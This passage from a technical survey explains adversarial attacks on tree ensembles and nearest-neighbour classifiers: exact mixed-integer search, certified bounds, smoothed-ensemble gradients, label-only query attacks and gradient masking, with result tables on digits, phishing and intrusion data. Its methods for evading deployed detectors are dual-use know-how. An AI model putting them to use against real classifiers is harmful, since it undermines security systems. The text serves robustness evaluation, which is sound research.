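Solving the program took Kantchelian and colleagues from a few seconds to 30 minutes per image, so they added a faster search called symbolic prediction. In each round, it makes the single-feature change that moves the ensemble's total furthest towards the other label.

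If "high" counts as +1 and "low" as −1, the total in the vote example is 3. Lowering x₂ by 0.125 brings it to 1, and then lowering x₁ by 0.125 brings it to −1, which changes the label. The first change leaves the label the same, but the drop in the total shows progress. The gradient of the total is still zero, but this search uses finite steps, from 1/256 of a pixel's range to the whole range, which can cross a threshold.

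To choose which pixel to change, symbolic prediction follows the original image down each tree once. At each split on the way, it checks whether changing the tested pixel would send the image down the other branch. If so, it follows both branches and adds the difference between the two leaf values to that pixel's total. A pixel that isn't tested on the image's path through a tree cannot affect the tree's output by changing alone, so the search ignores it in that tree. For 1,000 trees of depth 4, this takes roughly 17,000 operations, compared with roughly 3 million for changing each of the 784 pixels in turn and running all the trees again.

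Symbolic prediction can miss adversarial examples. Suppose a tree votes "low" only if x₁ and x₂ are both at or below 0.5. From (0.60, 0.55), lowering either feature alone leaves the total unchanged, so symbolic prediction gives no basis for choosing one change over another. The mixed-integer program considers both changes together. Like other attacks, symbolic prediction therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

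### Handwritten 2s and 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They trained the classifiers on 11,876 images and measured distances for 100 test images that every classifier labelled correctly. The boosted ensemble, trained with XGBoost, had 1,000 trees of depth at most 4. Apart from the two linear models, all the classifiers had similar, very low error rates on unchanged images.

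| Classifier | Distance measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | exact | at the bottom in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| Random forest | exact | at the bottom in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| Logistic regression, ℓ1 penalty | exact | much more fragile than with the ℓ2 penalty |
| Logistic regression, ℓ2 penalty | exact | more robust than with the ℓ1 penalty |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | exact | very similar to the neural network |
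| Neural network, three hidden layers | upper bound | very similar to the linear groups |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | upper bound | apparently the hardest to fool |

The paper charts the distances and gives few numbers in the text. In the 2015 version, changing 8 of the 784 pixels was enough to fool the boosted trees on the median image. Comparisons in that version imply a median of about 15 pixels for the two groups of linear classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the changes that fooled the tree ensembles as negligible in ℓ1 and ℓ2.

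The table mixes exact distances with upper bounds. Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact method for the neural network and the Gaussian SVM, so they used projected gradient descent, with a one-feature-at-a-time search for ℓ0. These two models may therefore be closer to the trees than the chart shows. The distances for the linear groups and the two logistic regressions are exact, as they are for the trees, and the trees were more fragile than all three.

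The searches on tree ensembles did not always reach an exact answer. In the 2015 version, every ℓ2 search on the boosted trees hit its one-hour time limit, and the distances were the best the solver had found by then. The 2016 version reports optimal results in all four norms. But on an ensemble trained by adversarial boosting, which adds adversarial examples during training, the ℓ0 search was still running after a day. An unfinished search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a model is not shown to be robust just because the program is hard to solve.

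FGSM would have left all 100 images unchanged on both the original boosted trees and the random forest, but for each image the solver found a small change that fooled the ensemble. FGSM's failure was therefore gradient masking for every image whose minimum distance was within the attack's budget.

### Why one tree is easy and many are hard

For a single tree, the search only has to measure the distance to each leaf with a different label and take the smallest, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For an ensemble, the search has to cover combinations of leaves, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

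Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this search is at least as hard as 3-SAT, so a fast method that works for every tree ensemble is unlikely to exist. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Each condition can be turned into a small tree that outputs 1 when the assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The ensemble returns "yes" only if the outputs add up to the number of trees. If it returns "no" for the input in which every variable is false, then an input with another label exists only if some assignment satisfies every condition.

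So even deciding whether any change can alter the label, without looking for the smallest one, is as hard as 3-SAT. This decision problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

This is a worst-case result, and trained ensembles are often much easier, as the solver's times of a few seconds show. Zhang and colleagues also note an exception: boosted trees with one split each can be handled exactly in polynomial time. In the vote example, for a given ℓ∞ budget, one can check separately whether each feature can cross its threshold, then add up the votes. With a budget of 0.07, only x₂ can cross, so the label is safe. With 0.10, x₁ can cross as well. This method works because the best change to each feature doesn't depend on the others. In deeper trees it can, because one leaf can require conditions on several features.

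### Proving a lower bound

Chen and colleagues instead looked for a distance within which they could prove that no adversarial example exists. For a given distance, they discard every leaf that the input cannot reach within that distance. They then add up the worst remaining leaf value from each tree, which would be the worst possible total if the leaves could all combine freely. If even this total keeps the original label, the input is certified at that distance. A binary search then finds the largest distance that passes.

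However, the worst leaves often cannot occur together. Suppose an input has x₁ = 0.52 and a budget of 0.05, and a positive total would change its label. One tree adds 1 if x₁ is at or below 0.50 and subtracts 2 otherwise. A second tree subtracts 2 if x₁ is at or below 0.50 and adds 1 otherwise. The worst leaves add up to +2, so this simple test cannot certify the input. But no value of x₁ reaches both of those leaves, and the true total is always −1.

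Chen and colleagues avoid such false alarms by merging trees. Within a small group of trees, they list all combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap, and treat each combination as a single leaf of one larger tree. This is manageable because if every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all of them share a common region, so the program has to check only pairs. Merging all the trees would give the exact answer but take exponential time, so they stop after merging a few. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) identifies this merging step as Chen and colleagues' main contribution.

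For boosted trees on the 2-versus-6 task, their certified ℓ∞ distance averaged 0.046, against an exact average of 0.057. Computing it took 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 23 seconds for the exact distance. Letting the integer variables in the mixed-integer program take fractional values, without searching further, gave a bound of 0.016, for the same reason that the vote example gave 0.017 instead of 0.10.

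The method also works for boxes of other shapes. Chen and colleagues used it to find pixels that cannot change a digit's label on their own, whatever value they take. Such a pixel may still matter to an attacker who can change several at once. In the vote example, none of the three features can change the label alone, but a small change to two of them together can.

### Searching combinations of leaves

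Zhang and colleagues looked for small adversarial examples in less time than the exact program needs. Their attack starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original. At each step it considers combinations of leaves that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that still give the wrong label, and moves to the one whose region is closest to the original input.

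In the vote example, the attack might start where all three trees vote "low", at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.40. Switching the third tree back to "high" reduces the distance to 0.10 and keeps the wrong label by two votes to one. Switching either of the other trees back as well would restore the original label, so the attack stops at 0.10, which is the true minimum.

The search gives a worse result if it starts from an input where only x₁ and x₃ are low. The distance is again 0.40, and to reach the minimum the search would have to raise x₃ and lower x₂. But raising x₃ first restores the correct label, and lowering x₂ first does not bring the input any closer, so the search takes neither step. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 20 random inputs and trying random changes when the search gets stuck.

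The next table gives average ℓ∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues attacked ensembles that Chen and colleagues had supplied. The two groups' averages from the exact program differ slightly, and both ran it on only 50 inputs for the slowest data sets.

| Data | Chen and colleagues: certified | Chen: exact | Zhang and colleagues: exact | Zhang: leaf search | Time per input, exact and leaf search |
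|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.013 s and 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.084 s and 0.002 s |
| Digits, 2 v 6 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 28.7 s and 0.22 s |
| Digits, all ten | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 375 s and 0.24 s |
| HIGGS (physics) | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 52 min and 0.04 s |

The leaf search was 13 to 87,000 times as fast as the exact program in these ℓ∞ tests. Its distances were close to exact on some data sets but about twice the exact values on the ten digits. Relying on it alone would overstate the digit classifier's robustness, though by far less than relying on FGSM would.

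The gradients are zero in every row, but the exact distances vary widely. On the ten digits, the average image needs a change of only 0.014, or less than four of the 256 grey levels, to be misclassified. At the budget of 0.25 used in the 2016 transfer experiments, almost any failure of a gradient-based attack on this ensemble would therefore be due to gradient masking. On the breast-cancer data, the average input has to move by more than a fifth of a feature's range. At a budget of 0.05, many of those inputs probably have no adversarial example for an attack to find, although an average doesn't show how many.

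Exact distances also cover only the inputs tested. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small tree with a robust accuracy of 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another with nearby points. In the one-split tree with a threshold at 0.50 and a budget of 0.05, an input at 0.56 is robust and one at 0.54 isn't. Calzavara and colleagues propose to count an input only if the label is also stable for all its neighbours. They check this by analysing the trees, independently of the test data, and marking regions where no permitted change can alter the label.

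### A smoothed ensemble

Another way to attack an ensemble is to give it gradients. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, take a trained ensemble and replace each hard split with a gradual one, much as the soft-min attack did for nearest neighbours. Instead of going left or right, an input goes partly both ways. The share that goes right at a threshold t is

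1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t)/τ)),

where τ is called the temperature. The smoothed ensemble has a derivative everywhere, so an attacker can run ordinary gradient-based attacks on it and try the results on the original.

With a temperature of 0.05, the three votes in the example become 88, 73 and 99.97 per cent "high". The derivatives are about 2.1 for x₁, 3.9 for x₂ and 0.007 for x₃. From them the attacker can tell that x₁ and x₂ are close to their thresholds and x₃ is not. The attacker could not learn this from the original ensemble, because its gradients are zero. FGSM with a budget of 0.10 lowers all three features, and the original ensemble then returns "low".

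*Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* compares decision surfaces to illustrate the trade-off in choosing a temperature. A low temperature keeps the boundary close to the original but leaves most of the surface flat. At 0.005, the derivative for x₁ falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. FGSM uses only the derivative's sign, so it still works in principle, but a computer may round such a small number to zero. A high temperature gives usable gradients but changes the classifier. At a temperature of 1, the smoothed ensemble labels (0.45, 0.45, 0.90) "high" because the strong third vote outweighs two weak ones, while the original ensemble labels it "low".

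An attack through the smoothed ensemble may fail because of the temperature, so a failure doesn't show that no adversarial example exists.

### Glitches and sparse trees

Tree ensembles can also change their label and then change back within a very small input range. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. Their example is a university admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They measure a glitch by dividing the smaller of its two jumps in output by the width of the range.

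An attack that only tests the ends of a range can miss an adversarial example inside a glitch. Suppose an ensemble returns "high" everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.51. An input at 0.48 is just over 0.02 from an adversarial example. A step of 0.05 takes it to 0.53, where the label is "high" again, and a binary search between the two points fails because their labels match. Exact search finds the narrow region because it represents every split with its own variable.

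Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to judge whether a breast tumour was malignant and found a glitch in its response to a feature that measures the concave parts of cell outlines. As the feature increased, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. Finding glitches is NP-complete for ensembles of trees of depth 4, and Chandra and colleagues based their search on the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. In most cases the search could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

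Exact search can find the minimum distance at which a classifier changes its label, but whether the new label is wrong depends on the data. Using the verification tool of Chen and colleagues on one of their boosted ensembles, Chandra and colleagues found 258 violations of robustness near the 2,200 test points checked. In 35 of them, training examples with different labels also lay within the permitted distance, so the true class may change there. In 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, which makes the ensemble's change of label suspicious. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to tell.

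Small, simple trees can be fragile too, even though they have fewer boundaries. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) prove this for rule lists with yes-or-no features in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only. In the list "if A, then 0; otherwise, if B, then 1; otherwise 0", every input that gets a 1 has A false, so switching A to true changes the answer for all of them. In general, when each rule tests a single feature, changing one feature per input is enough to raise the error greatly unless the classes are very unbalanced.

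This result applies to ℓ0 but not to other norms. Any input to the one-split tree has an ℓ0 distance of 1, because changing its only feature far enough always changes the label. Its ℓ∞ distance may still be large, as it was at 0.90. Whether a sparse tree with continuous features is fragile in ℓ∞ depends on how close its few thresholds are to the data.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping many different models of nearly equal accuracy and switching to another when an attacker breaks the one in use. Adversarial examples made for the old model may then fail, but that means only that they don't transfer to the new one. If the new model is another short rule list, an attacker who can read it needs only to find the feature in its first rule.

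## Boosted trees attacked through predicted labels alone

Exact search needs the ensemble's thresholds and leaf values, which the owner of a deployed model usually keeps private. An attacker who sees only labels has less information, because the ensemble returns the same label at almost every point near the input. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that such an attacker can measure and that varies smoothly in most places. They used it to attack neural networks and boosted trees.

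### The distance to the boundary in one direction

The attack measures how far an input x, with label y, must move in a direction θ before the label changes:

g(θ) = min λ > 0 such that f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

Dividing by ‖θ‖ gives the direction a length of 1, so λ is a distance. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum adversarial distance in ℓ2, and the attack searches for the direction that gives it.

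Suppose a classifier has two features and one split, which lies 0.1 away from the input along x₁. Moving a distance λ at an angle a to that axis changes x₁ by λ cos a, so the input reaches the split when

g = 0.1 / cos a.

At 60 degrees g is 0.2, and at 59 degrees it is 0.194, so the attacker learns that turning towards the axis reduces g. It falls to 0.115 at 30 degrees and reaches its minimum of 0.1 on the axis. The model's gradient is zero throughout, but g has a useful slope because it depends on where the boundary is.

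At 90 degrees or more, the line never reaches the split and g is infinite. Cheng and colleagues avoid such starts by trying 100 random directions and keeping the one with the smallest g. To measure g, they request labels at regular intervals along the line until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval. Seven more labels narrow an interval of 0.01 to less than 0.0001.

To estimate the slope, the attack turns θ slightly by adding βu, where u is random and β is 0.005, and measures g again:

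(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u.

The attack averages 20 such estimates and moves θ in the opposite direction. At seven labels per measurement, one step uses about 150 labels. Using fewer labels per measurement would not work. In the example, turning by 0.005 radians from 60 degrees changes g by only about 0.0017. If the halving stopped at an interval of 0.01, both measurements could be the same, and g would look as flat as the model.

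### Results on boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues trained two boosted ensembles with LightGBM, a widely used software package. The first had 100 trees of up to 100 leaves and classified MNIST digits with 98.09 per cent accuracy. The second had 255 trees of up to 500 leaves and classified particle collisions in the HIGGS data. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance of the adversarial examples from the original inputs after attack runs of three lengths.

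| Run | HIGGS: labels requested | HIGGS: distance | Digits: labels requested | Digits: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,229 | 0.3458 | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| Medium | 11,139 | 0.2179 | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| Long | 29,598 | 0.1704 | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

A distance of 0.55 is small for a digit. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it would change each by about 0.02, or five grey levels. On a neural network trained on the same digits, the attack got down to 1.049 after 51,683 labels, and the strongest gradient-based attack in the comparison got down to 0.992. All these distances are upper bounds, but the network would be as fragile as the trees only if its true average were little more than half of what the gradient-based attack found. The trees were therefore probably more fragile, even though they have no gradient for an attack to follow.

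On HIGGS the distance was still falling when the longest run ended, so more labels would probably have reduced it further. On the digits it had almost stopped falling, which could mean that the attack was near the minimum or that it was stuck.

Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2015, using exact search, that boosted trees are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Cheng and colleagues present their later attack as the first demonstration of this, but what it added was the ability to work from predicted labels alone, on ensembles with up to eight times as many leaves.

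### Getting more from each label

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the decision boundary. On digits, their method found closer adversarial examples with 51,683 predicted labels than the Boundary Attack did with 143,357. They ran the comparison only on neural networks, so it doesn't show which attack works better on trees.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) keeps the definition of g but needs only one label to find out whether a small change in direction makes g larger or smaller. In the example, the attacker already knows that g is 0.2 at 60 degrees. Moving 0.2 at 59 degrees changes x₁ by 0.103, which crosses the split and changes the label, so g is smaller in that direction. Moving 0.2 at 61 degrees changes x₁ by only 0.097, and the label stays the same.

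*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates a direction at the boundary. According to *Back in Black* (2021), the attack adds noise to the input until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary between the original and noisy inputs. There it tries small random moves. With a single split, about half of these moves cross it. Adding up the moves that change the label and subtracting the others gives a direction that points roughly along x₁. This works even though the gradient is zero on both sides of the split, because the estimate only needs the labels to differ.

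Researchers are still developing such attacks. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) proposes a way to speed up the search over directions, and *Boundary on the Table* (2025) proposes label-only attacks for structured data, where trees are especially common.

### Getting stuck

A search that follows the slope of g can stop at a direction that is better than nearby directions but far from the best. This can happen in the ensemble of three one-split trees from the previous section, where the input is (0.60, 0.55, 0.90), every threshold is 0.5 and two votes must change. Suppose the search has reached the direction that lowers x₁ by 0.10 and x₃ by 0.40, a distance of 0.412. The best change lowers x₁ and x₂ instead, at a distance of 0.112. The second tree's vote changes only after the search has turned about 7 degrees towards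 x₂. Until then g rises slightly, to 0.415, so the search rejects small turns in that direction.

Cheng and colleagues prove that their method converges if the slope of g never changes abruptly. But a tree's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles, and g can have a kink or a jump where they meet. Even where the assumption holds, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is nearly zero. The search can get stuck at such a point, as it can in the direction at 0.412.

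Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by running label-only attacks on boosted trees for which they also had exact distances. Two of them, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, had worked on the attack of Cheng and colleagues, so they had little reason to make this approach look bad. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances. Its fourth column is for Cube, an attack that uses the model's score as well as its label.

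| Data | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Diabetes | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Digits, all ten | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Clothing images | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

On the breast-cancer data, the label-only attacks came within about 16 per cent of the exact distance. On the ten digits, Sign-OPT's distance was about 14 times the exact one, and HopSkipJump's was about 8 times. An evaluator with only Sign-OPT might conclude that the average digit withstands a change of 0.19, when 0.014 is enough to change its predicted label.

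The choice of norm doesn't explain the gap, since Sign-OPT's average ℓ2 distance on the ten digits was 1.20, 28 times the exact average of 0.043. Although the LightGBM ensemble that Cheng and colleagues attacked was a different model, its true distance may also be far below 0.55. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* scored its models with an ℓ∞ version of Cheng and colleagues' attack and describes the exact distances as comparable, but that evidently can't be assumed for other ensembles.

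### Finite differences on a flat surface

Some attackers see a model's scores, such as "82 per cent phishing", but not its gradient. The ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) attack estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time by a small amount δ and dividing the change in the loss by δ. In an earlier version of *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out that such finite differences fail on labels, because a small change to the input rarely changes the label. Finite differences also fail on the scores of tree models.

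Suppose an ensemble has 100 evenly spaced thresholds on a feature that runs from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.0001. The two points fall on opposite sides of a threshold about once in a hundred tries, and the rest of the time the estimate is zero. When they straddle a threshold and the loss changes by 0.05, the estimate is 500, but it reflects only that threshold, not the next one 0.01 away.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show that gradient masking made an XGBoost detector of phishing links look robust to ZOO. The model's accuracy on unchanged links was 0.981. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, its accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump, and 0.362 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

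Giving ZOO more queries didn't strengthen the attack. Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of features it probed per call from 6 to 48 and, in a separate test, the number of steps from 20 to 200, but the average accuracy stayed the same both times. They did not vary δ in these tests, although a larger δ would cross more thresholds.

Gradient estimates can work on trees if the changes are large enough. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* tests NES, which estimates a gradient from many random changes to all the features at once. With a budget of 0.2, NES cut a random forest's accuracy on income data from 77.59 to 7.24 per cent, while purely random changes cut it only to 43.71 per cent. Averaging over many random changes has much the same effect as smoothing the ensemble.

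The phishing figures come from single runs with unequal numbers of queries, and the attacks could give yes-or-no features in-between values that no real link has. Label-only attacks also weren't reliably better than ZOO. On the UNSW-NB15 network-traffic data, the random forest's average accuracy was 0.844 under HopSkipJump, 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump had only 20 random moves to estimate each direction among more than 40 features, and Rajhans and Khawarev attribute its weak result to this small number.

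Researchers still use ZOO to test defences that contain trees. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds XGBoost and LightGBM to an ensemble that detects network intrusions, and reports improved robustness under FGSM and ZOO. Results from those two attacks alone are weak evidence of the boosted trees' robustness.

### Stepping over a split

Large steps can instead jump over a narrow region with a different label. Cube can do this because it changes a few randomly chosen features to the ends of their permitted range and never tries values in between. It keeps the change if the score moves towards another label.

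In the glitch example from the previous section, the label is "low" only between 0.50 and 0.51. With a budget of 0.05, Cube moves from 0.48 to 0.53 and misses the glitch. With a budget of 0.025, it moves to 0.505 and succeeds. A larger budget cannot make a model more robust, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. If an attack succeeds less often as the budget grows, it is failing to find adversarial examples that are within reach.

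This may be why Cube's average distance on the breast-cancer data was 0.530, more than twice the exact distance. Zhang and colleagues call Cube unreliable on that data but don't give a cause. On the digits, clothing images and web spam, Cube came much closer to the exact distance than the two label-only attacks did.

Measuring g can miss a narrow region too. Suppose the same ensemble also returns "low" above 0.90, and the attacker knows that 0.95 is "low". Binary search between 0.48 and 0.95 tries 0.715, which is "high", and then searches only above it. It ends at 0.90 and reports a distance of 0.42 instead of 0.02. Checking points at regular intervals first helps only if one of them lands inside the narrow region. So the measured g is an upper bound, even for a single direction.

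Label-only attacks like these start from an input that the model misclassifies and keep it misclassified, so they nearly always return an adversarial example. Cheng and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on their neural networks. An attack counts as a failure when the example it returns is further from the original input than the budget allows. This may happen because the attack used too few label queries, followed a direction that only looked best, or stepped over a region, or because the model really is robust. Exact search can distinguish these causes. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), query attacks had almost no effect on two tree ensembles, and exact search confirmed that the ensembles were robust within the permitted changes.

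## Nearest-neighbour classifiers measured by geometry

The 2016 transfer experiments did not establish how far a nearest-neighbour classifier's inputs are from its decision boundary. The positions of the classifier's stored examples completely determine that boundary, and in 2019 researchers began using those positions to compute minimum adversarial distances.

### The boundary between two stored examples

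With k = 1, the label changes when the input enters the Voronoi cell of an example from another class, so the minimum adversarial distance is the distance to the nearest such cell.

Suppose the classifier has stored only two examples: a, which has the same class as the input x, and z, which has another. The attacker adds a change δ, and the new input is on the boundary when it is equally far from both:

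‖x + δ − z‖² = ‖x + δ − a‖².

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling what they share leaves

2δ · (z − a) = ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − a‖².

The right-hand side is fixed. The shortest δ that satisfies the equation points in the direction from a to z, and its length is

‖δ‖ = (‖x − z‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖z − a‖).

With a = −1, x = 0 and z = 3, this is (9 − 1) / (2 × 4) = 1. The boundary is at 1, halfway between −1 and 3.

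The shortest way for x to reach the boundary between a and z is to move in the direction from a to z. Some early attacks instead moved the input straight towards a stored example of another class, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the resulting distance can be arbitrarily far from the minimum. For example, put x at (0, 0), a at (12, 5) and z at (12, −6). Moving straight down, which is the direction from a to z, reaches the boundary after 0.5, but moving towards z reaches it only after 1.12.

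### One quadratic program for each stored example

With more stored examples, crossing one boundary may not be enough to change the label. Suppose x is at (0, 0), two examples of its class are at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and z is at (4, 0). The formula gives a distance of 1.34 from x to the boundary between z and either of the other two examples. But the nearest point on the boundary between z and (0, 2) is (1.2, −0.6), which is closer to (0, −2) than to z, so the label there is unchanged. The nearest point to x that is at least as close to z as to both other examples is (1.5, 0), so the minimum adversarial distance is 1.5.

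Wang and colleagues write this as a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities. For each stored example z of another class, the program is

minimise ‖δ‖² such that δ · (z − aᵢ) ≥ (‖x − z‖² − ‖x − aᵢ‖²) / 2 for every stored aᵢ of x's class.

The length of the shortest δ from all these programs is the exact minimum distance. None of the variables has to be a whole number, so the computation takes polynomial time. The same problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles.

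Solving every program can still be slow, even in polynomial time, because on MNIST there are about 54,000 per test image, one for each stored image of a different digit. Wang and colleagues use the two-example formula to skip nearly all of them. The change must cross the boundary between z and each aᵢ, so it is at least as long as the largest distance to any of those boundaries. If that lower bound exceeds the shortest adversarial change found so far, the program for z can't find a shorter one. Starting with the closest z, they solved only 2.53 programs per image on average.

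The smallest of these lower bounds over all z is also a quick certificate. In the example above it is 1.34, slightly below the true value of 1.5.

### Exact distances for digits and clothing

Wang and colleagues computed average ℓ2 distances for 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format.

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
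|---|---|---|
| Certificate from pairs of examples | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| First quadratic program only | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Attack on a smoothed version | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight towards another class, best of ten tries | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

Attacking a smoothed version of the classifier, as Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, overestimated the exact distance by only 8 per cent on the digits and 12 per cent on the clothing. Smoothing therefore recovers most of the information that is missing from the classifier's flat output.

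The nearest-neighbour classifier's exact distance for the digits, 1.491, is about 35 times that of a boosted tree ensemble for the same ten digits. The ensemble had an exact average ℓ2 distance of 0.043 in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also measured exact robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The nearest-neighbour classifier mislabelled 3.41 per cent of unchanged digits and 27.06 per cent under the worst permitted change. So 72.94 per cent of the digits were robust to changes of this size. Another 23.65 per cent were cases of gradient masking, which the classifier labelled correctly when unchanged but mislabelled under the worst permitted change. On the clothing images, 21.75 per cent were robust and 54.78 per cent were cases of gradient masking.

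A small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, did worse on the digits, where an attack with the same budget raised its error to 81.68 per cent. Networks trained to resist attacks do much better. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites an accuracy of 88.79 per cent for an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.3, though that figure is only an upper bound. The nearest-neighbour classifier reached 72.94 per cent at a budget of 0.1 and cannot do better than that at 0.3.

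### Regions for trees and for larger k

Yang and colleagues generalised the exact method in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. Their region-based attack works on any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides and gives every input in a region the same label. For a given input, the attack finds the closest point in each region with a different label, then picks the closest of those points. The regions are Voronoi cells for 1-nearest neighbour and the boxes defined by the leaves for a decision tree.

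For larger k, each possible set of k nearest neighbours has its own region, so n stored examples can produce up to "n choose k" regions. For n = 2,000, that limit is 2,000 regions at k = 1, about 1.3 billion at k = 3 and about 265 trillion at k = 5. Each region can have up to k(n − k) flat sides, which is 9,975 at k = 5.

Yang and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that searches only the regions around nearby training examples with other labels. They used 50 examples for 3-nearest neighbours and 100 for random forests. Every region it searches contains a training example, so it can miss a closer region that contains none.

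The next table gives average ℓ∞ distances for 1-nearest neighbour on two-class problems, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues first compressed each image to 25 numbers, so the image distances don't measure changes to pixel values.

| Data | Exact | Towards another class | Label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues | PGD on a smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 v 7 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 |
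| T-shirts v shirts | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.187 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.358 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.165 |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.102 |

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack on a smoothed version of the classifier found distances up to six times the exact ones. It had come within 12 per cent in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different norms and features, which may account for some of the gap. Yang and colleagues also used one fixed amount of smoothing for every data set, while Wang and colleagues tuned each attack until it always succeeded. An evaluator who relied on the fixed setting would have judged the classifier to be several times as robust as it was.

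The approximate region-based attack came within about 4 per cent of the exact distance for 1-nearest neighbour on every data set. For random forests there was no exact distance to compare with, and the approximate attack beat the label-only attack on only about half of the data sets.

Yang and colleagues also attacked single decision trees, and their results show how much the 2016 leaf-walking attack overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Across nine data sets, the 2016 attack's average distances were 1.2 to 5 times the exact ones. On the digits 1 and 7, it found a distance of 0.219, while the exact distance was 0.123.

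### Gradients from the stored examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier's output has no useful gradient, but the distance from the input to each stored example does. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, built an attack on those distances. It picks a few nearby "guide" examples, half from the input's own class and half from another class. It then minimises

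Σᵢ max{ wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − t²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖².

Here gᵢ is a guide example, and wᵢ is 1 if the guide comes from the other class and −1 if it comes from the input's own class. The threshold t is the distance from the changed input to its k-th nearest neighbour. A guide from the other class adds to the sum while it is further away than t, and a guide from the input's own class adds to it while it is closer. The attack therefore changes the input to bring guides from the other class into its k nearest neighbours and move guides from its own class out of them. The constant Δ prevents ties, and c sets the weight on keeping the change small.

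An earlier attack by Sitawarin and Wagner fixed t and the guides at the start, and both became outdated as the input moved. The new attack recalculates them every 20 steps. It also starts from several places, including nearby examples of other classes, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

They tested it on full-size images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 stored images of each digit. The table compares average ℓ2 distances and total running times.

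| k | Approximate region-based attack | Sitawarin and Wagner, old attack | Sitawarin and Wagner, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (2 hours) | 3.434 (1 minute) | 2.748 (5 minutes) |
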